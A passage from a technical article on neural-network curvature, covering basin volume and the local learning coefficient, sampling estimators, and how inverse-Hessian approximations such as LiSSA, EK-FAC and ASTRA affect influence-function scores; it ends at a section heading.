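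The quadratic formula also fails at small eigenvalues. With ε = 0.01, the ellipsoid extends 141 units along a direction with curvature 10⁻⁶ and 1,414 units along one with curvature 10⁻⁸. A million weights of typical size 0.02 form a vector of length 20, so for the formula to hold, the loss would have to stay quadratic over distances about 7 and 71 times the length of the weight vector. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite volume.

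### The local learning coefficient

The two-weight network has an exactly flat direction because its minima form the curve ab = 4. The loss is at most ε in the strip where ab is within √(2ε) of 4. Between a = 1 and a = 4, this strip has an area of 2√(2ε) × log 4. Dividing ε by four therefore halves the area, whereas in an ordinary two-dimensional bowl it would divide the area by four.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Watanabe developed for models with such flat directions, describes a basin by how fast its volume shrinks. For small ε, the volume within a bounded neighbourhood of a minimum follows

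V(ε) ≈ C ε^Λ (−log ε)^(k−1),

where C is a constant and k is a whole number, usually less important than Λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named the exponent Λ the local learning coefficient and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks. At an ordinary minimum with no flat directions, Λ is N/2. On the curve ab = 4 it is ½, half of what the parameter count suggests. A lower Λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens.

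Λ has an advantage over sharpness because smooth, invertible changes of the parameters don't change it. The weights (2, 2) and (4, 1) have sharpness 8 and 17, but Λ is ½ at both. Its disadvantage is that it doesn't depend on the size of any nonzero curvature. Each of the million eigenvalues above contributes ½ to Λ whether it is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, although the volumes in the two cases differ by a factor of 10^1,000,000.

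The rank r of the Hessian (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) limits Λ from both sides:

r/2 ≤ Λ ≤ r/2 + (N − r)/4.

The lower limit holds because the basin's width in each curved direction shrinks as ε^½. The upper limit holds because the loss grows at most as the fourth power of the distance in a direction with zero curvature, so the width there shrinks no faster than ε^¼. If the loss grew as the cube, it would fall on one side and the point would not be a minimum. If the target of the two-weight network were 0 instead of 4, the Hessian at a = b = 0 would be zero and Λ would be ½, which equals the upper limit.

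These limits are of little use for a large model. If a 7-billion-parameter model had a Hessian of rank one million, Λ could be anywhere from 0.5 million to 1.75 billion. Lanczos also cannot determine the rank. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) proposes getting it from the average loss under a particular kind of random noise. The standard estimator of Λ also uses noise.

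### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that combines gradient steps with noise. Starting from the trained weights θ*, with n training examples and β = 1/log n, the method has three steps:

1. Move the weights by −(s/2)(nβg + γ(θ − θ*)), where s is the step size, g is the gradient on a small batch, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards θ*. Then add Gaussian noise with variance s to every weight.
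2. Repeat until the loss stops rising, discard the steps so far, and average the loss over further steps.
3. Subtract the loss at θ* from this average and multiply by nβ.

The result approximates Λ because of how the noise spreads out. If we ignore the pull, the walk in a direction with curvature h settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(nβh). On average, this adds ½h · 1/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ) to the loss, which becomes ½ after multiplying by nβ, for any h > 0. An exactly flat direction adds nothing.

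With the pull back to θ*, however, a direction contributes ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ), which is close to ½ only if h is much larger than γ/(nβ). With a million examples and γ = 1, that threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The million eigenvalues in the earlier example would contribute about 34,000 in total if each were 10⁻⁶ and 360 if each were 10⁻⁸, although their true contribution to Λ is 500,000 in both cases. The estimate would therefore differ between the two cases, but it would give neither Λ nor the volume.

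Short runs raise the threshold much further, because the walk takes about 1/(snβh) steps to spread out in a direction with curvature h. Lau and colleagues used 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-18 classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. If the loss is roughly quadratic, that is too few steps for directions with curvature well below 0.4 to contribute fully, so the estimate is closer to a count of fairly steep directions than to the theoretical exponent.

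In one demanding test, Lau and colleagues used the method to obtain accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row, and mathematicians have worked out their exact coefficient. The test was probably easier than measuring a language model, because many directions in a deep linear network are exactly flat and the large inputs in the test make the others steep. A language model's eigenvalues instead fall gradually towards zero, with no clear gap at which to stop counting.

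*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks. Each was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Plain SGLD also underestimated the coefficient at the flattest minima. Versions that adapt the step to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes but overestimated the coefficient at less flat minima. Existing convergence proofs do not cover these networks because the proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and nobody has explained why sampling works as well as it does.

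A bad estimate can be hard to spot when the true value is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested attention heads in a small transformer and found that plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values when the step was too large. A sampler with RMSProp scaling, which divides each parameter's step by its recent gradient size, failed visibly instead. The subtraction in step 3 can also give a negative value if the starting point is not a minimum or the walk moves to a region of lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports runs in which a badly chosen step size let the walk move to a different state with lower loss.

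Comparing estimates between similar networks is safer than interpreting a single value, provided the sampler's settings stay the same. In the ResNet-18 experiments, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy. Sharpness also follows the learning rate, so these results don't show that the coefficient predicts generalization for any reason beyond its own link to the learning rate. A low coefficient doesn't guarantee a simple function. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, and the coefficient is 1/16 for the lookup table and ½ for the identity.

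### Walking outwards in random directions

A more direct way to measure volume is to pick a random direction u, find the distance r(u) from the centre at which the loss first exceeds a threshold, and repeat. If the straight line from the centre to every point in the region stays inside the region, its volume is c_N times the average of r(u)^N over all directions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that this measure omits low-loss areas reachable only by a curved path. It defends the measure partly on the grounds that the whole basin may be infinite and its test loss may vary from place to place.

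*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that the sampling error is much worse, because the volume estimate, though unbiased, is almost always far too small in practice. In a quadratic basin, the radius r(u) in direction u satisfies r(u)² = 2ε/(uᵀHu), and for nearly every random direction uᵀHu is close to (tr H)/N. A typical sample therefore gives the lower bound on the volume that the trace already provides. The missing volume comes from rare directions in which the basin extends much farther, since the radius is raised to the power N, but a few thousand samples will almost never include one of these directions.

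Suppose a Hessian has a million eigenvalues, half equal to 1 and half equal to 10⁻⁴. The distance to the basin's edge in a typical direction depends on their ordinary average, about 0.5, but the basin's volume depends on their geometric mean, 0.01. A volume estimate based on typical directions is therefore too small by a factor of about 10^850,000, and taking ten times as many samples would barely help.

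Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling directions in which the basin is long more often. They multiply each random direction by a matrix P with determinant 1, which stretches it towards flatter directions, and then correct for the uneven sampling. If the basin is an ellipsoid and P is proportional to H^(−½), every sample gives the exact volume. For large networks, they build a diagonal P from the Adam optimizer's running averages of squared gradients. The chance of an estimate being 10^m times too large is at most 10^(−m), so the best candidate for P is the one that gives the largest estimate.

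In a network with 4,810 parameters, the Adam-based P worked much better than plain sampling, but a P built from the full Hessian hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the flattest directions at the centre may not quite match those in which the region extends furthest. If so, even a perfect Hessian at the trained weights would be a poor measure of the basin's shape.

They also measured the region around Pythia 31M, a small language model, in which predictions stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the original model's, rather than using a loss threshold. They weighted each point in the region by its probability under random initialization and estimated the chance of landing there at random at about one in 10^360,000,000. The true chance is very probably higher, but they say it is unclear by how much.

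The estimated volume grew roughly as ε^(N/2), as it would for a basin with no flat directions, although learning coefficients are usually well below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their choice of divergence or the weighting by initialization may explain the discrepancy. The sampling could also explain it, because nearly every random direction has some component along a curved direction. This makes r(u) grow as √ε and r(u)^N as ε^(N/2), even if most eigenvalues are zero.

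Differences between networks may be more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, its estimated volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network, with and without the correction. But both networks' estimates are lower limits, so the true difference could be larger, smaller, or in the opposite direction.

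The comparison bears on the volume hypothesis, the idea that training finds networks that generalize well because such networks occupy more of the parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tests this idea without using the Hessian. For networks whose weights can take only two values, it estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient-based training generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume therefore seems to explain more of the generalization when there is more training data, at least in these networks.

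### What random-direction plots show

Many papers illustrate a basin by plotting L(θ + αη + βδ) against α and β, where η and δ are random Gaussian vectors. The curvature of this surface along η at the centre is ηᵀHη, a one-probe Hutchinson estimate of the trace. A bowl-shaped plot therefore shows that the average curvature is positive, but not that it is positive in every direction.

Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out how often plots of the loss along random directions fail to show a saddle, a point where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. When the Hessian had 500 eigenvalues of 1 and 500 of −1, about 30% of the plots failed to show the saddle. With 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and 800 of −1, about 99.5% failed. The trace in the second case is 200, and a single-probe estimate of it has a standard deviation of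 60, so a random direction rarely has negative curvature.

They found the same problem in ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 parameters. Its largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4, but a plot of the loss along random directions looked like a minimum. Plotting along the eigenvectors for those two eigenvalues revealed the downward direction. In a ten-layer network trained to fit a curve, the eigenvector plot contained a point with a training loss more than 26% below the lowest in the random plot.

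Plots along random directions also hide steep, narrow directions. In Mistral 7B, λ_max is about 70 million times the average eigenvalue, so a typical random direction looks about 70 million times flatter than the steepest one. These plots also miss the path that training took. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) found that random directions captured orders of magnitude less of the movement than a direction along the path did. The plots show how the loss responds to random noise in the weights, but one can measure that without drawing a surface.

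### Connected minima and the curvature between them

In 2018, two groups showed that curved paths of low loss often connect networks trained from different random starting points, so the picture of separate bowls is also misleading. Yet ordinary training settles near one solution and rarely moves along such a path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) attributes this to changes in curvature along the path.

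The explanation uses a valley with a level floor along y and walls of varying steepness, where the loss is ½g(y)x². Random noise keeps pushing the weights up the walls. Where g is larger, the slope pushes them back harder, towards the wider part of the valley. If T is the strength of the noise, on average this is equivalent to adding ½T log g(y) to the loss. (The paper's formula omits the ½, which doesn't affect the direction of the push.) With many steep directions, the added term is ½T Σ log λᵢ, where λᵢ is the curvature in direction i. The same sum determines a basin's volume. If the curvature rises by 1% in each of 1,000 directions, the weights spend about 145 times less time there.

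On the two-weight network's curve of minima, sharpness is lowest at (2, 2). Noise would therefore tend to move the weights from (4, 1) towards (2, 2), even though the loss is zero at both points.

Di Carlo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They joined pairs of trained networks with a chain of intermediate networks and adjusted the chain to keep the loss low. The loss was often lower along the path than at its ends, but λ_max and an approximation of the trace both rose sharply between the ends. They then started training at points along the path, returning the weights to it after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, in some cases while the loss was rising. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which add noise, made them drift faster. The drift is stronger evidence than the curvature measurements because it does not depend on estimating eigenvalues.

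They also trained pairs of networks that shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. Longer shared training led to lower loss on the straight line between the finished networks. Curvature still rose along that line even when the shared part was long enough to remove most of the rise in loss. Two models can therefore appear to share a basin when judged by loss alone, even though noisy training would have difficulty moving between them.

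Other low-loss paths between the same networks might not have this rise in curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods favour certain paths, though curved and straight paths gave similar results. They suggest that curvature barriers may keep training away from solutions that overfit, but they did not test this. Their networks were all small image classifiers, so the strength of such barriers in language models is unknown.

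## How do errors in the inverse Hessian change influence scores?

Influence functions, which trace a model's outputs back to its training examples, rely on the inverse of the Hessian. Inversion gives the most weight to the smallest eigenvalues, which Lanczos cannot resolve. Adding a damping constant makes errors in those eigenvalues almost harmless, but it also changes what the score predicts. Even with damping, a more accurate inverse gives scores that agree better with the results of retraining.

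### From a training example to a score

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The derivation starts from the weights θ(ε) that minimize L(θ) − εℓ_m(θ), where ℓ_m is the loss on training example m. Setting ε = 1/n removes the example from the average. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ_m(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives Hθ′ = g_m, where g_m is the gradient of ℓ_m. Removing the example therefore moves the weights by about (1/n)H⁻¹g_m. If g_q is the gradient of some output of interest, the query, that output changes by about 1/n times the influence score

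g_qᵀH⁻¹g_m.

Suppose a model has one weight θ, a loss of ½(θ − y)² on each target y, and 100 targets with mean 5. The best θ is 5 and H is 1. For an example with target 15, g_m is −10, so the formula predicts that removing it lowers θ by 0.1. The actual decrease is 10/99, or about 0.101.

The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum where H is invertible. In large networks, the loss has many flat directions and H has negative eigenvalues, and developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

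### Why small eigenvalues matter most

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the components of g_q and g_m along eigenvector i, the influence score is Σ aᵢbᵢ/λᵢ. Suppose there are two directions, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, and both gradients have components 10 and 0.1 along them. The dot product of the gradients is 100.01, almost all of it from the steep direction. The influence score is 1 + 1 = 2, half from each direction. Estimating the large eigenvalue as 110 changes the score to 1.91. Estimating the small one as 0.001, an error of only 0.009, changes it to 11.

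The equal contributions in this example are typical. For cross-entropy loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix G is the average of ggᵀ over gradients g computed on words drawn from the model's own predictions. The mean squared component of such a gradient along eigenvector i is therefore λᵢ, and the inverse of G divides this by λᵢ, leaving 1. On average, every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue contributes equally to the influence of such a gradient on itself. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the few thousand steepest directions could account for less than a millionth of the total.

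The amount of training data needed also depends on the smallest eigenvalue. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound for simpler models such as logistic regression. The squared error from using a finite sample is at most p²/(μn), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue, n is the number of examples and p is an effective number of parameters. The bound doubles when μ halves, and it is infinite if any direction is exactly flat. A solver that approximates the inverse adds further error.

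### What damping does to the question

The usual remedy is to replace H⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹. G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding a positive damping term λ makes every denominator positive. With λ = 1, the score in the two-direction example is 1.00, and estimating the small eigenvalue as 0.001 instead of 0.01 changes it by about 0.01%. The flat direction contributes 1% of the score, down from half without damping.

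A little algebra shows what remains. The damped score equals

(1/λ)(g_qᵀg_m − Σ aᵢbᵢλᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)).

The influence score is the gradients' dot product with the high-curvature directions mostly removed. Directions with eigenvalues far below λ receive nearly the same weight, so their exact curvature hardly matters. Klochkov and Liu used λ = 5 in their examples. Their trace for Mistral 7B implies that at most 0.2% of the eigenvalues exceed 0.05, and treating the rest as zero would change the weights of those directions by less than 1%.

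Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steep directions hold general features of language, such as sentence structure, and the flat ones hold more specific content. They tested this on OPT 1.3B with ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Unrelated sentences had lower influence similarity than gradient similarity, so removing the steep directions made the paraphrases easier to tell apart from unrelated sentences. The result is consistent with the algebra, although the test used only twenty sentences.

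Damping also has a meaning in terms of retraining. It is equivalent to adding a penalty ½λ‖θ − θₛ‖² that holds the weights near their trained values θₛ. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out the full objective that damped Gauss-Newton influence approximates:

(1/n) Σᵢ D(zᵢ(θ), zᵢ(θₛ)) − εℓ_m(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θₛ‖².

Here zᵢ(θ) is the network's output on example i, and D, the Bregman divergence, measures how far that output has moved from its trained value. For squared error, D is half the squared distance between the two outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. Bae and colleagues call the result of minimizing this objective the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes how the model would change if it fitted example m less well but kept its other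 predictions and its weights close to their current values.

G is exactly the right matrix for this question, because the derivative of D with respect to every output is zero at θₛ, which makes the residual R vanish. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the training loss curves downwards along (1, 1), but D curves upwards because moving in that direction takes the prediction away from its current value.

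Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
2. Damping holds the weights near θₛ.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model simply by training it for longer.
4. The influence formula is linear in ε, but the true response is not.
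5. The solver only approximates the inverse.

The first three parts dominated in every network tested, and the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer transformer language model, the largest part came from stopping early. Stronger damping reduced the fourth and fifth parts but increased the second.

They also removed random training examples from a subset of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. The table gives Pearson correlations.

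| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Their experiments removed 20 examples, one at a time. With 20 unrelated pairs of values, a correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so most of the correlations with retraining are compatible with zero. The correlations with the PBRF are far too high to be chance, though a few extreme examples may have raised some of them. For LeNet, the rank correlation was only 0.52.

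A damped influence score can therefore approximate the PBRF accurately but still fail to predict the effect of deleting a training example and retraining, and better curvature estimates would not fix this.

### Solving for the inverse with LiSSA

Koh and Liang computed the inverse product with LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm). It finds the vector u = (G + λI)⁻¹g by gradient descent on ½uᵀ(G + λI)u − uᵀg, whose minimum is at that vector. Each step uses the matrix G_B of a new batch:

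u ← u − η[(G_B + λI)u − g].

Stopping early adds damping that nobody chose. With the full-data G and a start from zero, the component of u along eigenvector i after J steps is

aᵢ[1 − (1 − η(λᵢ + λ))ᴶ]/(λᵢ + λ),

where aᵢ is now the component of g. In the flattest directions, u cannot grow beyond about ηJaᵢ, however small the eigenvalue. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that the effect is close to using a damping of λ + 1/(ηJ).

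For Mistral 7B, Klochkov and Liu recommend η = 0.0002 and 2,000 steps at λ = 5. The flat directions then reach 86% of their correct values. The shortfall is nearly the same in all of them, so it should barely affect how the training examples rank. If λ were 0.001, with the same η and number of steps, the hidden damping would be 2.5, or 2,500 times the stated value. The flat directions would need ten million steps to reach 86% at λ = 0.001.

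Small batches can prevent LiSSA from converging at all, even if the step size suits the full-data matrix. Klochkov and Liu assume that the variation between batches of size B satisfies

E[G_B²] − G² ≤ (C/B) tr(G) G,

with C around 2. Ignoring λ, a step then multiplies the expected squared error along eigenvector i by at most (1 − x)² + κx, where x = ηλᵢ and κ = ηC tr(G)/B. The first term is what the full-data matrix would give, and the second comes from sampling. If x lies between 0 and 1, their sum stays below 1 as long as κ is below 1. The natural step size is 1/λ_max, which leads to the condition

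B ≥ 2 tr(G)/λ_max.

This formula gives about 110 images for ResNet-18, 31 tokens for OPT, 50 for Llama-1 and 205 for Mistral, using the same traces and sharpness values as the earlier calculation of the number of probes. One ordinary text usually contains enough tokens. For ResNet-50 the formula gives 87 images, but Klochkov and Liu list 5, which is probably a mistake.

This use of curvature estimates tolerates large errors. If the trace were 10% too low and λ_max 10% too high, the recommended batch would be about 18% too small, and a text of 512 tokens would still be more than twice the length required for Mistral. The assumption about variation between batches is a bigger worry, because it requires gradients for different tokens in the same text to be mostly uncorrelated, and the trace of Llama-1 varied enormously from batch to batch. A batch well above the minimum is therefore safer.

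Batch size also limits the final accuracy, because at a fixed step size, taking more LiSSA steps does not remove the sampling error. On ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu compared batches of 100 and 200 images with the average of ten runs on batches of 10. The average converged more slowly, even though the ten runs together used as much data as one run with batches of 100.

They then compared influence scores from LiSSA and the PBRF for 25 training images and 500 test images. For some training images the scores agreed closely, and for others both were almost zero. For a third group both scores were large but disagreed, probably because fine-tuning on the PBRF objective moved the network too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. This matters because people usually look for the training examples with the largest scores.

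### EK-FAC, one layer at a time

LiSSA needs a separate run for every query. EK-FAC instead builds one approximation of G that serves all of them. It treats each layer separately and uses the structure of a layer's gradient. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient with respect to W is the product daᵀ. For each layer, the method has five steps:

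1. Run the model on a sample of data, with targets drawn from its own predictions, and record a and d for every token.
2. Average aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and average ddᵀ to get a matrix S.
3. Find the eigenvectors of A and of S. Each pair, one from A and one from S, defines a direction in the layer's weights.
4. Measure the mean squared gradient along each of these directions and use it as the eigenvalue.
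5. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, write it in terms of these directions, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and convert back.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block of G has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. A and S have 16.8 million entries each.

An older method, K-FAC, skips step 4 and multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S instead. This is correct if a and d are independent. Suppose a layer has one weight, and (a, d) is (2, 0) on half the examples and (0, 2) on the other half. The gradient ad is always zero, so the true curvature is zero. K-FAC multiplies the mean of a² by the mean of d², both of which are 2, and gets 4, while EK-FAC measures the squared gradient directly and gets 0.

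EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but keeps its directions, and small errors in direction can cause large errors in the inverse. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, and EK-FAC's directions are off by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. EK-FAC estimates the smaller eigenvalue as the mean squared gradient along its flat direction, which is about 1.0 because that direction includes 1% of the steep curvature. This estimate is 100 times too large, so without damping the inverse gives that direction 1% of the weight it should have. Running EK-FAC on more data would not correct this error.

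Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues, and conclude that EK-FAC's error on large models is much smaller than LiSSA's. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the true eigenvectors, so the bound leaves out the curvature between layers and any error in the eigenvectors.

EK-FAC is nevertheless a common choice for language models because it takes little compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses EK-FAC with damping.

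### Correcting EK-FAC with ASTRA

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues introduced, ASTRA, combines the two methods. It follows LiSSA's iteration but multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's damped inverse. If P is the EK-FAC matrix and λ̃ its damping, the update is

u ← u − α(P + λ̃I)⁻¹[(G_B + λI)u − g].

If the iteration starts from zero with α = 1 and λ̃ = λ, its first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct that answer using products with the actual G, which includes the curvature between layers. With the full-data G, the bracket is zero only at the correct solution, so errors in P affect how fast the iteration converges but not where it ends up. Dividing by P also evens out progress across steep and flat directions. In most of the tests, ASTRA converged in fewer than 200 iterations, whereas LiSSA can take thousands.

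Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of influence scores with the linear datamodeling score. They drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data, and retrained the network on each subset with several random seeds. For each query and subset, they averaged the network's actual output over seeds and predicted it by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between actual and predicted outputs over the 100 subsets, averaged over queries. For GPT-2, this took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

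ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the influence scores of models trained from different seeds often raised this to about 0.6. The largest improvement over EK-FAC was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where the averaged score was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC probably did poorly there because it makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, including that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated.

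For normally distributed outputs, a rank correlation of 0.25 means the method puts two random subsets in the right order 58% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 67%, and at 0.6 to 71%. The score is also based on predictions for removing half the data at once, so it is weak evidence of whether the top-ranked training example is the right one.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the flat directions matter. On two image datasets, with a damping of only 10⁻⁴, they kept only the part of the solution in directions whose EK-FAC eigenvalue exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. Each group of flatter directions they added raised the score. The directions whose curvature is hardest to estimate therefore carry information about the effect of training data. Strong damping keeps that information because it gives all the flat directions about the same weight, whereas some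 faster methods discard it by keeping only the top eigenvectors.

### Which approximation costs the most accuracy

Going from H to K-FAC takes four steps: replacing H with G, ignoring curvature between layers, factoring each layer's block as in EK-FAC, and dropping the eigenvalue correction. Hong and colleagues measured how much each step degrades influence scores in networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For every setting, they ran about 5,000 retrainings, using 100 subsets and 50 seeds.

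More accurate curvature generally gave better linear datamodeling scores. The full Hessian and G did best, followed by separate layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows each step's share of the total rise in approximation error and of the total loss in score, for networks of depth 8 and width 16.

| Step | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of lost score, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost score, 1,000 epochs |
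|---|---|---|---|---|
| H to G | 4% | 72% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| G to separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The steps that added the most error did not always lower the score the most. After 10 epochs, switching from H to G added little error but accounted for most of the lost score. R was large then because the networks still fitted the data badly. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the curvature between layers caused 8% of the error and nearly half of the lost score, although the methods' scores were close by then, so there was less to lose. Deeper networks were also harder to approximate.

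These results depend on how Hong and colleagues handled small eigenvalues. They used no damping, inverted only the eigenvalues whose magnitude exceeded 10⁻⁴, set the rest of the inverse to zero, and did not try other cutoffs. The cutoff may have affected the comparison, since Wang and colleagues found that including directions with eigenvalues of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ still improved scores. Damping as large as Klochkov and Liu's would probably shrink the differences between methods.

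The benefit of the eigenvalue correction may not carry over to language models either. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found no clear improvement from it in GPT-2-type models and used plain K-FAC. They used compressed gradients and tested whether high-scoring texts had a known property, not whether the scores predicted the results of retraining.

### Testing the curvature between layers

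In 2026, Granziol and Juarev tested how much curvature lies between the layers of two larger models. They drew a random unit vector v and computed Hv. For each transformer layer, they then set v to zero outside the layer, multiplied the resulting vector by H, and compared the two products within the layer. A relative error near 0 and a cosine near 1 would mean that the curvature between layers is negligible.

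| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, on WikiText | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 | 0.0044 |

The figures are averages over layers. Granziol and Juarev conclude that treating layers separately can fail badly, and that fine-tuning may make the failure worse. But the second result is larger than exact arithmetic should produce.

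Write the full product within layer b as F = M + K, where M = H_bb v_b comes from the layer itself and K = Σ H_bc v_c comes from all the other layers c. The relative error is ‖K‖/‖F‖. If we flip the sign of v_b and leave the rest of v alone, we get another probe that is just as likely as the first. The flip changes the sign of M but not of K, so MᵀK averages to zero over probes. Therefore

E‖F‖² = E‖M‖² + E‖K‖²,

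and the expected squared error E‖K‖², taken relative to E‖F‖², cannot exceed 1 for any Hessian.

The relative error from a single probe can exceed this limit. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, where each weight is its own layer, the first layer's relative error is 2 for the probe (1, 1) and 0.67 for (1, −1). The ratio of the mean squares is 4/5. In a layer with millions of weights, M and K should usually be close to perpendicular, unless a few large eigenvalues dominate both, so an average of 1.21 over 24 layers, with a standard deviation of only 0.15, would be surprising.

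The cosine is a second check. If M and K are perpendicular, the cosine between F and M is ‖M‖/‖F‖, so the squares of the cosine and the relative error should add up to 1. The sum is 0.98 for Qwen and 1.47 for DeepSeek Coder.

Noise in the products would explain the excess. Two independent noise vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0 and a relative error of √2, or 1.41. The DeepSeek figures are compatible with noise making up about 47% of the squared length of F and real curvature between layers making up the rest, with any contribution from within the layer too small to detect. Based on the length of the difference, F had a length of about 0.0036 in a typical layer, so the length of the noise would be about 0.0025.

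The fine-tuning run used mixed precision, which does many calculations with 16-bit numbers. Granziol and Juarev estimate the error of a 16-bit product at about 10⁻², or 0.002 per layer if it spreads evenly over 24 layers. That is close to the noise implied by the test, though their estimate assumes a well-chosen step size and a gradient of length about 1. In Qwen, F had a length of about 0.087, so noise of the same size would hardly matter.

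Dropout is a less likely cause. The model stayed in training mode, so dropout could have added noise to each finite difference, but models with this architecture normally have it turned off. Dropout noise would probably also have been much larger than 0.0025, unless the gradients were tiny. Computing the same product twice would detect dropout noise, and repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would detect rounding error. Until someone runs these checks, the DeepSeek result is poor evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the connections between layers.

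The Qwen result looks sound, but much of the error comes from the number of layers. Each layer has one block of H for its own parameters and 27 that pair it with other layers. If all 28 blocks had entries of the same typical size, the relative error would be 0.98 and the cosine 0.19. The measured values imply that squared entries are about three times as large within a layer as between layers, which is not nearly enough to justify ignoring the blocks between layers.

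The 94% error need not carry over to influence scores. The test multiplies by H, so steep directions dominate it, whereas influence functions multiply by a damped inverse of G, which suppresses those directions. Suppose G is a 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 0.1, and each weight is a separate layer. Multiplying (1, 1) by G gives (0.2, 0.2), but ignoring the curvature between layers gives (0.1, 0.1), an error of 50%. With a damping of 5, multiplying by the damped inverse gives 0.192 in each entry, or 0.196 if the curvature between layers is ignored, an error of 2%. With a damping of 0.01, the values are 4.8 and 9.1, an error of about 90%. How much the missing curvature matters therefore depends on the damping, and comparing EK-FAC with ASTRA on the same queries would measure its effect on influence scores.

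### Methods that avoid the inverse

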